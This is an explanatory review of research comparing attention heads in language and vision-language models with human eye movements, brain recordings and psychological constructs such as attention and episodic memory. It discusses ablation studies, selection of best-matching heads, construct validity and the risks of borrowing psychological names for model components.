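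### People reading a model's answers

In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 24 people as they read pairs of answers to a prompt and chose the better one. They compared total reading time, the number of fixations and the length of the first fixation with attention in BERT, RoBERTa, Llama, Mistral and other models. They averaged the heads within each layer, then used each model's best-matching layer for their main comparisons.

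The older BERT models matched readers' gaze better than the much larger Llama and Mistral models, and Llama 3 and 3.1 matched it less well than Llama 2. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues suggest that BERT has an advantage because it uses the words on both sides of a position, while Llama uses only earlier ones. These results show that how closely a model matches gaze isn't a measure of how capable it is.

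Word length may account for part of the match. In this dataset, it correlated with total reading time at 0.43. Long words also tend to split into several tokens, and the researchers summed the attention on each word's tokens, so a long word could receive more attention just because it has more tokens. Ranking words by length alone would show how much of the correlation length explains.

### Reporting only the best match

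A model has hundreds or thousands of heads, so some will match human gaze by chance. Suppose that none of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small tracks gaze, and that their measured correlations with gaze vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the heads vary independently, the highest correlation will be about 0.13 on average. Reporting only that head would make a chance result look like a real match. Picking the best layer has the same problem to a lesser degree, and the problem grows with the number of heads or layers.

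Cross-validation removes the luck by choosing the head on one part of the data and scoring it on another. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, split 200 photographs into five groups, chose the head that best matched people on four groups, and scored it on the fifth. They repeated this until each group had been used once for scoring, then averaged the scores.

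Choosing and scoring a head on the same photographs would have inflated its correlation by at most 0.003, because each score was already an average over many photographs and people. In each of the two transformer-based models they trained themselves, the researchers selected the same one of 32 heads in all five rounds.

In Molmo, a model with 7 billion parameters and 784 heads, the best head differed between rounds on one of the two tasks. The scores of the top two heads differed by less than 0.001, so calling either of them "the" human-like head would be arbitrary. Even when the choice is stable, the best head's score describes only one head out of many. For text, Brandl and colleagues found that attention flow generally matched gaze better than the best last-layer head did, even when they picked that head separately for each sentence, which makes chance matches more likely.

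### What a good match to gaze can consist of

In Christian and colleagues' study, 49 people either described a whole scene or said what one person in it was paying attention to. The researchers trained four captioning models, pairing each of two image-reading networks (a convolutional network, or CNN, and a vision transformer) with each of two text-writing networks (a recurrent network called an LSTM and a transformer). They divided each correlation by the average correlation between two participants, which was 0.248 for describing the scene and 0.272 for saying what the person was paying attention to. They also recalculated the scores to account for people's tendency to look at the centre.

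| What predicts people's gaze | Person's attention | Same, centre accounted for | Whole scene | Same, centre accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention of the CNN–LSTM model | 89% | 68% | 89% | 54% |
| Best head of the CNN–transformer model | 74% | 54% | 61% | 48% |
| Best head of Molmo | 86% | 78% | 94% | 89% |
| Where people looked in the other photographs | 74% | −2% | 94% | −3% |
| Outlines of the people in the photograph | 98% | 92% | 80% | 72% |

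A map made only from where people looked in the other 199 photographs matched gaze on the whole-scene task as well as Molmo did and better than any of the four trained models. On the other task, the outlines of the people in the photograph matched gaze better than every model did. A head could therefore match gaze quite well by attending to the centre of the photograph or to the people in it. All four trained models still matched gaze to some extent after the correction for the centre, so they had picked up something specific to each photograph.

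The CNN–LSTM model had the highest score of the four, but its attention was almost perfectly even. It covered the equivalent of about 195 of the image's 196 squares, while people's fixations covered the equivalent of 18 to 26. The rank correlation doesn't reflect this because it depends only on the order of the attention values, not on how much they differ. The transformer-based models' attention was more selective, like people's, but matched the locations of people's fixations less closely.

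Christian and colleagues also used the attention maps to predict brain scans from eight other people who had looked at photographs. The choice of text-writing network had the most effect on how well the maps predicted gaze, but it had no consistent effect on how well they predicted brain activity, which depended on the choice of image-reading network. The maps predicted activity in the parietal cortex, which neuroscientists associate with directing attention, less well than activity in visual areas, possibly because the people in the scanner had to keep their eyes on the centre. These results mean that the same model can be relatively human-like on one measurement and not on another.

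None of these gaze studies removed a head from a model to see what it contributed.

### Comparing a head's output with brain recordings

A brain recording is a voltage that varies over time, while a head's output is a list of numbers with no obvious counterpart in the voltage. Representational similarity analysis instead compares the two systems by which stimuli produce similar responses within each one.

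1. For each type of stimulus, the researcher averages the brain signal over many trials.
2. She calculates how different the signals are for every pair of types, for example as 1 minus their correlation. The results form a representational dissimilarity matrix.
3. She builds a second matrix in the same way from the head's outputs.
4. She calculates Spearman's correlation between the two sets of differences.

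With three types of stimulus there are three pairs, and the numbers might look like this:

| Pair | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in brain signal | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Difference in head output | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Both rows have the same order, so the score is 1, although the differences in the second row are much smaller. The score shows that the head separates the stimuli the way the brain signal does, but not what makes the stimuli similar in either case. For instance, two puzzles might produce similar brain signals because they are equally hard, and similar outputs from the head because they repeat a word in the same place.

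### The pattern-completion study

Pinier and colleagues ran the missing test by ranking heads on their similarity to brain activity during a task, removing them, and measuring the model on the same task. People saw seven icons in one of eight patterns and chose the eighth icon. After AAABAAA, for example, the correct choice is B. The models saw words instead of icons. They were given three solved examples of a pattern, followed by an incomplete sequence such as "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", and had to produce "risk" as the next token.

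The human data came from an earlier experiment with 25 adults, who each completed up to 400 trials over five sessions while researchers recorded their eye movements and electrical brain activity (EEG). Every time someone looked at part of the sequence, Pinier and colleagues took the next 600 milliseconds of signal from 17 electrodes at the front of the scalp. They averaged these segments over trials and people to get one waveform for each of the eight patterns. They could then compare the differences between the 28 pairs of waveforms with an attention head's outputs.

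They tested 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, mostly versions of Llama and Qwen, and gave every head three scores:

| Score | What it measures | How the researchers calculated it |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | whether the head separates the patterns as the brain signal does | representational similarity analysis on the 28 differences |
| Patching | whether the head helps to produce the right answer | scrambled the pattern in a prompt, restored the head's usual output, and measured the gain in the right answer's probability |
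| Concept | whether the head represents the abstract pattern | compared its outputs for the same pattern in English words, German words and symbols, with and without multiple-choice options |

The brain and patching scores were almost unrelated. Their rank correlation averaged 0.017 over the 17 models and never exceeded 0.077. The correlation between the brain and concept scores was slightly stronger on average, at 0.10, but ranged from −0.20 to 0.33. It was positive in every Llama model and negative in every instruction-tuned Qwen model.

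The figure of 0.017 is somewhat weaker evidence against the brain ranking than it looks. To save time, the researchers estimated the patching scores in most models from gradients. They checked this shortcut in one model, where it picked nearly the same top heads as full patching, but the two complete rankings correlated at only 0.60. Most heads have effects close to zero, so their order is largely noise, and no other ranking could correlate strongly with the complete list. Removing the heads is a better test because it depends mainly on whether the top of the brain ranking contains important heads.

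### Removing the heads

For each score, Pinier and colleagues removed heads by setting their outputs to zero, starting with the highest-scoring. At each step, they compared the model's accuracy with its accuracy after losing the same number of random heads. The table gives the largest average extra loss in accuracy across the models, and the share of heads removed at that point. The last two rankings use attention patterns that the researchers found among the most brain-like heads. "Repetition" heads attend to symbols that recur, and "novelty" heads attend to the symbol that appears only once.

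| Ranking | Largest loss beyond random removal | Heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Concept | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Brain | 12.8 points | 24.5% |
| Repetition | 11.2 points | 15.5% |
| Novelty | at most 0.3 points | – |

Patching selects heads for their effect on the answer, so it was bound to do well here. The comparison with random heads tests whether a head's resemblance to brain activity indicates its importance, and the results suggest that it is a weak indicator. Over the first 30 per cent of heads removed, removing heads in order of brain score did more damage than removing them at random in 15 of the 17 models. But a researcher who used the brain score to find the heads that affect an answer would miss most of those that patching finds. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the top 125 heads by patching score, about 2.4 per cent of the total, cut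 accuracy from 71.5 per cent to below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among the four options. When heads were removed by brain score in that model, accuracy stayed close to the level seen with random removal.

The averages probably understate all these effects, because one of the smaller models got only 25 per cent right even when intact and so had little accuracy to lose.

### Heads that look where people look

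Novelty heads showed the largest gap between resembling human gaze and contributing to the model's performance. Pinier and colleagues averaged the attention of the top 1 per cent of novelty heads in each model and compared it with the time people spent looking at each icon. The correlation averaged 0.373 and was positive in all 17 models. For repetition heads it averaged −0.285 and was negative in all 17. Yet removing novelty heads usually harmed performance less than removing random heads, and the difference reached 14 points when 30 per cent of the heads were removed.

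Before any adjustment, the novelty heads' correlation with gaze was slightly negative, at −0.051. It became positive only after the researchers subtracted the average for each position in the sequence from both the attention and gaze maps. So the heads' attention and people's gaze changed in similar ways from one pattern to another, but they didn't favour the same positions overall.

Those changes may have little to do with novelty. In five of the eight patterns, the symbol that appears only once is also the right answer, as with B in AAABAAA. The match averaged 0.47 on these five patterns and 0.12 on the other three. People may have looked at that symbol because it was unusual or because they had worked out that it was the answer, and these patterns can't show which. The heads with the highest patching scores also attended to it on the same five patterns, so looking at where heads attend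 couldn't distinguish those that produce the answer from those the model could do without. New patterns in which the rare symbol is never the answer would at least show whether people's gaze and the novelty heads follow the rare symbol or the answer.

Attention to the rare symbol is also not specific to brain-like heads. In the average model, 44.4 per cent of the 20 most brain-like heads had this novelty pattern, compared with 46.7 per cent of all heads. Repetition heads were slightly more common among the brain-like heads than elsewhere (22.6 versus 17.5 per cent).

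Repetition heads contributed to Llama-3.1-70B's answers but weren't the source of its information about the abstract pattern. They tended to have high concept scores, which suggested a link between the brain signal and the pattern. Pinier and colleagues tested this by removing 130 of them. Accuracy fell from 70.5 to 65.0 per cent, but a classifier could still identify the pattern perfectly from the outputs of later concept heads.

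### How firm the result is

The claim that novelty heads are dispensable depends on a comparison with random heads, which Pinier and colleagues matched by number but not by layer. Some layers matter more than others, so the highest-ranked novelty heads might simply be in less important layers. One of their own checks supports this possibility. Removing 130 novelty heads from Llama-3.1-70B, chosen from roughly the same layers as the repetition heads, lowered accuracy by 15 points, while removing the 800 highest-ranked novelty heads in the main experiment lowered it by only 8.

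Other results favour the researchers' reading. On seven of eight further tasks with Llama-3.1-70B, which included prose, retrieval and copying, removing heads by novelty rank did less damage than typical random removal. The random heads were no better matched by layer than in the main comparison, so repeating the tests with layer-matched controls would be more useful than adding a ninth task. The researchers also suggest that other heads may duplicate the novelty heads' function, much as backup name movers do in the indirect-object circuit.

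The brain score is also noisy, because each score rests on only 28 differences. Even if all 28 were independent, which they aren't, a head with no true similarity to the brain signal would often score 0.2 or −0.2 by chance. The problem of the best-matching head returns here too, since Llama-3.1-70B has 5,120 heads, and if they varied independently, the highest score by chance alone would be around 0.6. Some of the most "brain-like" heads may therefore be ordinary heads that scored high by chance, and removing them would have much the same effect as removing random ones. This noise could hide a real connection between resemblance and importance.

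Averaging all participants into a single signal makes this hard to check, and it gives more weight to participants with more usable data. The researchers could choose the heads using half of the participants and test whether those heads also resemble the brain signals of the other half. Using more patterns would also help. The researchers acknowledge that the signal can reflect visual inspection and puzzle difficulty as well as reasoning, and that other electrodes or brain scans might pick out different heads. The study is good evidence against using this brain signal to find the heads that solve this task, but weaker evidence about brain resemblance in general.

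### Results that point the other way

AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) found parts of language models that were both important and brain-like. They used a localizer, a technique neuroscientists use to find the areas of a person's cortex that respond to language. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (2025) applies the technique to grammar. The researchers in this study run a model on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, compare how strongly each unit responds to the two kinds, and keep the 1 per cent with the largest difference relative to its variability. A unit is a single number in the model's internal state, not an attention head.

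*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) reports that models did significantly worse on language tasks when AlKhamissi and colleagues removed the units their language localizer selected. Pinier and colleagues add that these units were more brain-like than random ones.

The two findings are compatible because the studies selected in opposite directions. AlKhamissi and colleagues chose units by how the model responded to language and then found that they resembled the brain, whereas Pinier and colleagues chose heads by their resemblance to the brain and then tested whether they were important. As an invented example, suppose a model has 1,000 units, of which 200 are brain-like, 10 are essential and 8 are both. Then 80 per cent of the essential units are brain-like, compared with 19 per cent of the rest. But only 4 per cent of the brain-like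 units are essential, so removing brain-like units at random would rarely remove an essential one.

Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, changed whole models instead of removing parts. They trained language models to predict brain activity poorly while still predicting text well, then compared them with well-matched models that predicted brain activity better. On more than 200 tasks covering meaning, grammar, discourse and reasoning, the models trained to predict it poorly did substantially worse.

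This is harder to dismiss as a coincidence, because the researchers changed the resemblance and performance changed with it. It suggests that the information that makes a model's internal states predictive of brain activity is also useful for language. However, training can alter many things at once, and making a model worse at predicting the brain may have removed linguistic information that any good language model would need, whether or not it resembles the brain. The result also concerns the model as a whole. Useful information could be spread over many heads, so that no single head's brain score shows how much that head contributes.

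### Gaze heads

*Gaze Heads* (Gandikota and Bau, 2026) uses the comparison with people only for the name. Gandikota and Bau noticed that people describing a scene look at each thing as they mention it, and asked whether any heads in a vision-language model do something similar. They used no recordings of human eye movements.

They showed Qwen3-VL-8B comic strips with six panels in a row and asked about each panel in turn. A head's gaze score is the attention it puts on the right panel, averaged over the six questions:

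gaze score = (A(1,1) + A(2,2) + … + A(6,6)) / 6

where A(k,k) is the share of the head's attention on panel k when the question is about panel k. A head that always puts 30 per cent of its attention on the right panel scores 0.30. A head that mostly attends to the text scores close to 0, even if the little attention it gives the image always goes to the right place. They called the top 100 of the model's 1,152 heads gaze heads. When the model described a whole strip unprompted by questions about single panels, these heads moved from panel to panel along with the description.

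Up to this point the evidence was correlational, like the match between novelty heads and human gaze. Gandikota and Bau then used 500 new strips and forced the 100 heads to attend to a panel the researchers had chosen while the model answered a general question about the story. Another language model judged which panel each answer described.

| Heads redirected | Answers that described the chosen panel |
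|---|---|
| 100 gaze heads | 83.1% |
| Random other heads | 14.6% |
| All 1,152 heads | 0.9% |

Guessing would give 16.7 per cent. Redirecting every head produced nonsense, so the effect doesn't come just from forcing the model to attend to one place. When the researchers switched panels in the middle of a description, the model finished its current statement and then described the new panel. With photographs, redirecting the heads to an object made the model name it 76.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25.9 per cent when other heads were redirected.

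This is strong evidence that gaze heads can control what the model describes, but showing that the model needs them would require an ablation like the one Pinier and colleagues used. Three of the other models tested, including two from the LLaVA family, had no comparable set of heads. In the weakest of the three, redirection worked only 8.3 per cent of the time, even with the best-performing number of heads. Gandikota and Bau suspect that gaze heads form when developers train the image-reading part together with the language model. The developers of these three models had kept that part fixed.

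The analogy with human gaze has not been tested. Researchers could test it by tracking people's eyes while they describe the same comics aloud, then comparing when the eyes and the gaze heads move to the next panel relative to the words. If people looked ahead before finishing a sentence and the heads switched only afterwards, the name "gaze heads" would be misleading about timing, although redirecting the heads would still change the model's answer.

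## Whether psychological terms fit model components

Researchers have borrowed many names from psychology, including "gaze head" and, most successfully, "attention" itself. Sceptics of the third view object that such a name implies predictions about many situations, and that researchers have usually checked only the one or two that led them to choose it.

### Attention in psychology and in a transformer

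Psychologists often describe attention as selection under limited capacity. People can't fully process everything they see and hear, so they process some of it at the expense of the rest. Grace Lindsay's 2020 review of attention in psychology, neuroscience and machine learning similarly describes it as flexible control over limited computational resources. But *No One Knows What Attention Is*, a 2019 paper by Bernhard Hommel and colleagues, argues that the word covers too many different processes to explain anything by itself. If this is right, researchers need to name a particular process before they can say whether an attention head attends as people do.

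The softmax does have something like a limited capacity. The weights add up to 1, so a head that reads more from one position must read less from the others. Suppose the right word has an attention score of 5 and every other word has a score of 0:

| Other words | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the right word | 94% | 60% | 13% |

The head does worse as the text gets longer, much as people do when they search a crowded picture. But if the right word's score were 10 instead of 5, it would keep 96 per cent of the weight even among 1,000 others, so the softmax doesn't set a fixed limit. Selection also doesn't reduce the head's computation, because the head computes a score for every position before it weights any of them. Other heads in the same layer can read other positions at the same time.

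An attention head does not have to place all its weight on the text. For example, the clearest induction head in GPT-2 small attends mostly to the start-of-sequence marker when the text contains no repetition.

### What a head would have to show

To earn the psychological name, a head would have to pass tests that it could fail:

| Property of human attention | Evidence for the name | Evidence against it |
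|---|---|---|
| Selection | the model makes less use of information that the head ignores | the model uses that information just as well |
| Limited capacity | carrying two items at once makes each less accurate | the head carries two items as well as one |
| Control by goals | a new instruction changes where the head reads in the same text | only the text matters |
| Costs of misdirection | a misleading cue lowers accuracy, and removing the head reduces that cost | the cost stays the same without the head |

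Gaze heads pass a version of the third test, since the question determines which comic panel they read. The fourth test comes from a standard experiment associated with the psychologist Michael Posner. An arrow points to one side of a screen, and a target then usually appears on that side. People respond faster when the arrow is correct than when there is no useful arrow, and slower when it is incorrect. The slower responses suggest that the arrow does more than make people alert, because alertness alone would speed up responses on both sides.

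A researcher could give a model two lists and a question, with a hint about which list contains the answer. With invented numbers, the model's accuracy might look like this:

| | Correct hint | No hint | Misleading hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Head X removed | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Head Y removed | 70% | 60% | 40% |

Both heads matter in the intact model, but only X behaves like a mechanism that directs selection, because the hint has no effect once X is removed. Removing Y lowers accuracy by 20 points whatever the hint, so Y probably performs a step the model needs whichever item it selects, such as copying the answer. Testing the ablations only on prompts with correct hints would have made Y look like the more important "attention" head.

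### How psychologists validate a construct

Psychologists have long had to name things that nobody can observe directly, a problem Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl addressed in a 1955 paper on psychological tests. A researcher who claims that a questionnaire measures anxiety can't compare the scores with anxiety itself, but she can check whether people with high scores sweat more before an exam, avoid the situations they fear, and score lower after an effective treatment.

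Cronbach and Meehl called such a web of predicted relations a nomological network. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) describes the view that a construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, and applies it to tests of what language models can do. The paper acknowledges that building the network is the main difficulty, especially for something as complex as reasoning.

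The website Mechanistic Validity applies the same idea to circuits and heads. It names no authors, so its verdicts carry no particular authority, but readers can check its arguments. Its *philosophy of science* page treats the attention pattern of a head on certain prompts as an observation and "name mover" as a theoretical term. To connect the two, researchers need a rule stating which measurable conditions a head must meet to count as a name mover. They should also state in advance which measurement, threshold and dataset would count against the claim. Otherwise they can explain away any failure, for example by saying that a poor circuit score only shows the mechanism is more widely distributed.

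Two kinds of evidence then matter. Convergent evidence comes from different methods of measuring the same construct that agree with one another. Discriminant evidence shows that measures of *different* constructs don't agree as closely. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske combined the two in 1959. If i and j are constructs and a and b are methods, then

r(i by a, i by b) > r(i by a, j by b)

where r is a correlation. Suppose a researcher measures "episodic memory" in every head of a model in two ways: how well its attention fits a human recall curve, and how much its removal damages answers about when something happened. She also measures how much each head's removal damages simple copying. If the recall fit correlates with the damage to memory at 0.2 and with the damage to copying at 0.6 (invented numbers), it is probably a measure of copying, however human the curve looks.

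Agreement between methods is also weak evidence if the methods share a source of error, as when a researcher uses patching both to find a circuit and to test it.

### Are induction heads the model's episodic memory?

Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of induction heads lists six predictions for the term "induction head" and marks all as confirmed. Three concern matching, copying and the link with a previous-token head. The other three are that the heads drive a model's ability to use repeated text, emerge suddenly in training, and appear in several families of models.

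This list is impressive, but the *Case Study* is too generous in places. It praises the mechanism for having exactly two components and no redundancy, then notes that larger models have redundant induction heads. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* also found the simple account incomplete. In a small model, that account explained only 35 per cent of the loss, while a slightly more general one explained 89 per cent. The heads also used information from several routes besides the previous-token heads.

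More importantly, none of the six predictions is about human memory. They could all be true of a head that has nothing in common with it. "Episodic memory", which in psychology means memory for particular events, needs predictions of its own:

| If induction heads are the model's episodic memory | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| they should favour neighbours in the list, especially later ones | mixed: many heads' scores fit, but most models' outputs don't |
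| one exposure should be enough | supported: they can continue a random sequence after seeing it once |
| heads with other functions should fit the recall curve less well | contradicted by at least one duplicate-token head |
| they should retrieve when something happened | a head with a time code does this in two Llama models, but the recall studies didn't test it for induction heads |
| removing them should damage memory for the text and spare general knowledge | partly tested: the *Case Study* reports little effect on tasks without repetition, but names no test of general knowledge |
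| similar lists should interfere with one another | not tested in the recall studies |
| what they store should outlast the current text | false by design: a head reads only the text in front of the model |

The last row suggests another possible term, "working memory", which psychologists use for the information a person keeps available during a task. A head that reads from the current prompt seems at least as close to that. But people can keep only a few items in working memory, while an induction head can find a match many thousands of tokens back. Each term fits some of the evidence, and we can't use a recall curve to choose between them unless the theories of the two kinds of memory predict different curves.

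A more modest claim could still hold, namely that some attention heads retrieve words by a procedure that CMR, the drifting-context theory of recall, also describes. Most of the untested predictions would then matter less, because the claim would no longer cover everything psychologists mean by episodic memory.

### From similar behaviour to shared mechanism

Even if the induction heads had passed every test in the table, a sceptic could question the reasoning. Written out, it runs:

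1. If the head works like human memory, its recall curve will look human.
2. Its recall curve looks human.
3. Therefore, the head works like human memory.

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, examine arguments in which researchers draw conclusions about the mind or brain from how closely a model approximates human behaviour or brain activity. According to the abstract of a talk on their paper at the University of Basel (2021), such arguments may at first look like modus ponens, a valid form, but end up as the fallacy of affirming the consequent. For example, if it rained last night, the street will be wet, but a wet street may also mean that someone has washed it.

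A researcher could make the argument valid by reversing the first premise to "If the recall curve looks human, the head works like human memory." But the sceptic disputes the reversed premise, and another human-looking curve would not establish it.

The best reply is that scientists rarely prove a mechanism by deduction. They ask how much more likely a result is if the mechanism is shared than if it isn't. Suppose a researcher gives a shared mechanism a 10 per cent chance, which is odds of 1 to 9. A result with a 90 per cent chance under a shared mechanism and a 60 per cent chance otherwise multiplies the odds by 1.5, and so raises the probability only to 14 per cent. A more diagnostic result, with chances of 80 and 20 per cent, multiplies the odds by 4. Here is what five tests of the second kind would do:

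| Outcome of the five tests | Odds | Probability of a shared mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| All succeed and are independent | 1,024 to 9 | 99% |
| Four succeed and one fails | 64 to 9 | 88% |
| All succeed but amount to one result measured five times | 4 to 9 | 31% |

Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* that a match is more persuasive when it covers many related effects, tasks and groups of people, because chance patterns and flexible analysis choices are then less likely to explain all of it.

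The reply works only if the results distinguish a shared mechanism from the alternatives, and some alternatives may predict a human-looking curve just as strongly. For instance, a head could copy the next word by using exact positions and still show a forward bias. The results must also be independent of each other. Forward asymmetry and the preference for neighbours both come from the same averaged curve, so they shouldn't count as two successes.

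Showing that one mechanism could produce a behaviour is also much easier than ruling out the others. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) makes this distinction for circuits. A single example shows that some circuit of a given size is enough, but showing that no smaller circuit is enough requires eliminating all the smaller ones. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so ruling out every circuit of one or two heads would mean eliminating 10,440 candidates. For a human recall curve, there isn't even a finite list of mechanisms that might produce it.

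### One problem, two procedures

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which someone can explain a system that processes information. The computational level covers the problem it solves, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry them out. Consider a person who is asked which letter comes after Q, and a model that has just read the alphabet followed by another Q:

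| Level | Person | Model with an induction head |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | find the letter after Q | find the letter after Q |
| Algorithmic | recite from an earlier letter, such as N, until Q, then say the next | match the new Q to the old one and read the next position |
| Implementation | neurons | arithmetic on a computer chip |

Both answer "R", so their answers can't reveal the difference, but response times might. Someone who recites from N should take longer to name the letter after Q than the letter after O, whereas the head makes its match in one step either way. A useful comparison with people therefore starts with two procedures and looks for a measurement that would differ between them.

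Philosophers use the term multiple realizability for the idea that different kinds of system can perform the same function. Shah and colleagues draw on it to warn that similar outputs can lead researchers to overstate how similar two systems are inside. *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (2024) argues that whether a function is multiply realizable is a separate question from whether the inside of a neural network is relevant to psychology, so someone can accept multiple realizability and still think that neural network models matter to theories of the mind. If a network and a brain solve a problem in different ways, psychologists learn at least that the problem has more than one solution.

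### Choosing what to compare

The alphabet example is difficult to apply in practice because a transformer passes every token through the same number of layers, so it has no obvious equivalent of a response time. A researcher would need a linking hypothesis about what in the model corresponds to response time. Shah and colleagues recommend stating such a hypothesis as the second of four stages in any comparison between a model and people.

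They illustrate the stages with Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which a person works out the missing picture in a grid.

1. The researcher adapts the task. Taylor Webb and colleagues replaced the shapes, sizes and colours with digits, which kept the relations between the pictures but allowed a language model to read them.
2. She states the linking hypothesis. She could let the model choose an answer as a person would, or check whether its internal states represent the relations in the puzzle.
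3. She compares the results, looking at which puzzles each side gets wrong as well as at the average score.
4. She compares several models, or versions of one model with parts removed, to find out which features the match depends on.

The choice at the second stage can decide the outcome. Shah and colleagues discuss four common options:

| What researchers measure in the model | What it stands for in people | Main weakness |
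|---|---|---|
| Distance between internal representations | judgments of similarity, or response times | depends on the layer and the measure of distance |
| Surprisal, or how improbable a word is | processing difficulty | larger models don't necessarily predict reading times better |
| Answers to the same instructions | answers | sensitive to the wording of the prompt |
| Length of the written reasoning | effort or response time | the reasoning may not be what produced the answer |

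Attention scores aren't on this list, and for induction heads the choice between scores and output probabilities largely determined whether recall looked human. Shah and colleagues conclude that a model matches human data only under a particular linking hypothesis. Trying scores, weights and outputs and reporting only the best match would create the same problem as reporting only the best of 144 heads. Shah and colleagues advise testing several linking hypotheses where possible, and comparing the model with simpler models as well as with people.

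For induction heads, the third stage would focus on conditions where CMR and exact copying predict different results. In the fourth, the researcher would remove the heads and check whether the human-like pattern disappears along with the copying. A simple program that looks up the last occurrence of a word would also be a good comparison. If it matched people as well as the model did, the model's match would provide little evidence about memory.

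### One head with several jobs, one job across several heads

These methods still assume that an attention head is the right unit to name. Shah and colleagues write that attention heads and other components don't map cleanly onto psychological constructs such as working memory.

One reason is that the same head can do different things. According to *Some common confusion about induction heads*, two name movers and two induction heads in the indirect-object circuit are all in the top 10 per cent of GPT-2 small's heads for both prefix matching and copying. All four would therefore count as induction heads on random tokens, yet in the circuit the two induction heads help to direct the two name movers. If passing the test were enough to make a head an episodic memory, two of the model's episodic memories would be helping to direct the attention of two others.

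The opposite problem is that several heads can do the same job. Bau Lab's *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* describes two kinds of induction head that work in parallel, one copying exact tokens and the other copying meanings. Either kind can copy an ordinary word. *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?*, a study of how these heads form, notes that little is known about why a model has more than one induction head and how they depend on each other.

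Neuroscientists have met the same difficulty in animals. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on a region of the mouse brain that prepares movements. When researchers briefly silenced the region in one half of the brain, its planning activity soon recovered. When they silenced it in both halves, the activity didn't recover before the movement was due. Either half could maintain the plan and restore it in the other, so it would have been a mistake to call one half "the planner". An experiment that silenced only one half would have made that half look unimportant.

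Damage can also make a part look more important than it is. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region stops the song at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover their song. The sudden silencing disrupts other regions that normally receive input from it. Hu and colleagues therefore distinguish a component's causal relevance (whether changing it affects the behaviour) from its causal role (the operation it performs). An ablation can show that a component is causally relevant without determining which operation it performs.

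They also recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis. A researcher who finds a promising head should check whether a group of heads, or a pattern across a whole layer, explains the behaviour better. Some earlier studies found that a circuit's procedure stayed fairly constant across training, tasks and model sizes, even when different heads carried it out. A psychological term might therefore describe the procedure accurately without describing any one head.

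### Sorting heads by stages of human thought

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, go furthest in the other direction. Their survey divides human problem-solving into four stages and assigns dozens of known heads to them:

| Stage | What a person does | Examples of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge recalling | remembers relevant facts | memory heads |
| In-context identification | picks out the structure and meaning of the text | previous-token, duplicate-token and name-mover heads |
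| Latent reasoning | draws conclusions | induction and inhibition heads |
| Expression preparation | puts the conclusion into words | amplification heads |

Most of the known heads belong to the middle two stages. Zheng and colleagues say this is because researchers have mainly studied how models use the text in a prompt. They cite neuroscience for the human stages, but say that a head's role resembles the functions of the brain "as its name suggests", which is a poor reason because engineers chose the name.

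The survey is a useful catalogue, but its four stages may not describe models accurately. Its account of the indirect-object circuit, for example, differs from the original findings. In the survey, the name movers bring both names to the end of the sentence during the second stage, and the inhibition heads suppress "John" during the third. Wang and colleagues found through path patching that the S-inhibition heads come first and direct the name movers to "Mary". The survey also includes an amplification head that boosts "Mary" at the end, but the original circuit has no such head, and the survey takes the name from work on multiple-choice questions.

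Zheng and colleagues allow the stages to occur in any order and to repeat, as they do in people. That may be realistic, but it means that no ordering of heads can count against the scheme. The categories also conflict with other psychological labels. The survey classes induction heads as reasoning, while Ji-An and colleagues compare them to episodic memory, which seems to belong under knowledge recalling. The two labels can't both be the best description of the same match-and-copy operation, and the survey offers no way to tell which is better.

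A researcher could make the scheme testable by asking several people to sort the heads independently, using descriptions that omit the heads' names. If they agreed, she could ablate equal numbers of heads from each category, matched by layer. Removing recalling heads should lower accuracy more on questions about facts than on questions about a supplied text, and removing identification heads should do the reverse. She should then repeat the test with non-psychological categories, such as "reads by position", "reads by content" and "changes what other heads read". If these predicted the drops in accuracy equally well, the comparison with human thought would not have improved the predictions.

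### Labels as working hypotheses

Researchers who use psychological terms can reply that they meant the terms to be provisional. Hu and colleagues point out that neuroscientists once proposed single "face cells" as an explanation of how the brain represents objects. The idea was too simple, but it led to better questions about what groups of cells represent and how other brain regions use the information. Hu and colleagues also think that a mechanism found in a model can suggest hypotheses about people or other systems, provided researchers test those hypotheses with new evidence from the people or systems concerned.

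In Bau Lab's work on the two kinds of induction head, researchers removed the heads that copy exact tokens. Llama-2-7b then began to paraphrase text that it would otherwise have repeated word for word, sometimes replacing "cases" with "times". Bau Lab compares this to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which people may read a word aloud as another with a similar meaning.

The comparison is useful because deep dyslexia has other symptoms that researchers can look for in the model. People with the disorder usually read concrete words such as "table" more accurately than abstract ones such as "justice", and struggle to read invented words. If the damaged model has a similar fault, it should replace abstract words more often than concrete ones and fail on nonsense strings. A difference between abstract and concrete words of equal frequency and length would be especially informative, because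 a loss of exact copying alone doesn't predict one. If there were no difference, researchers could drop the medical term and keep the finding about the attention heads.
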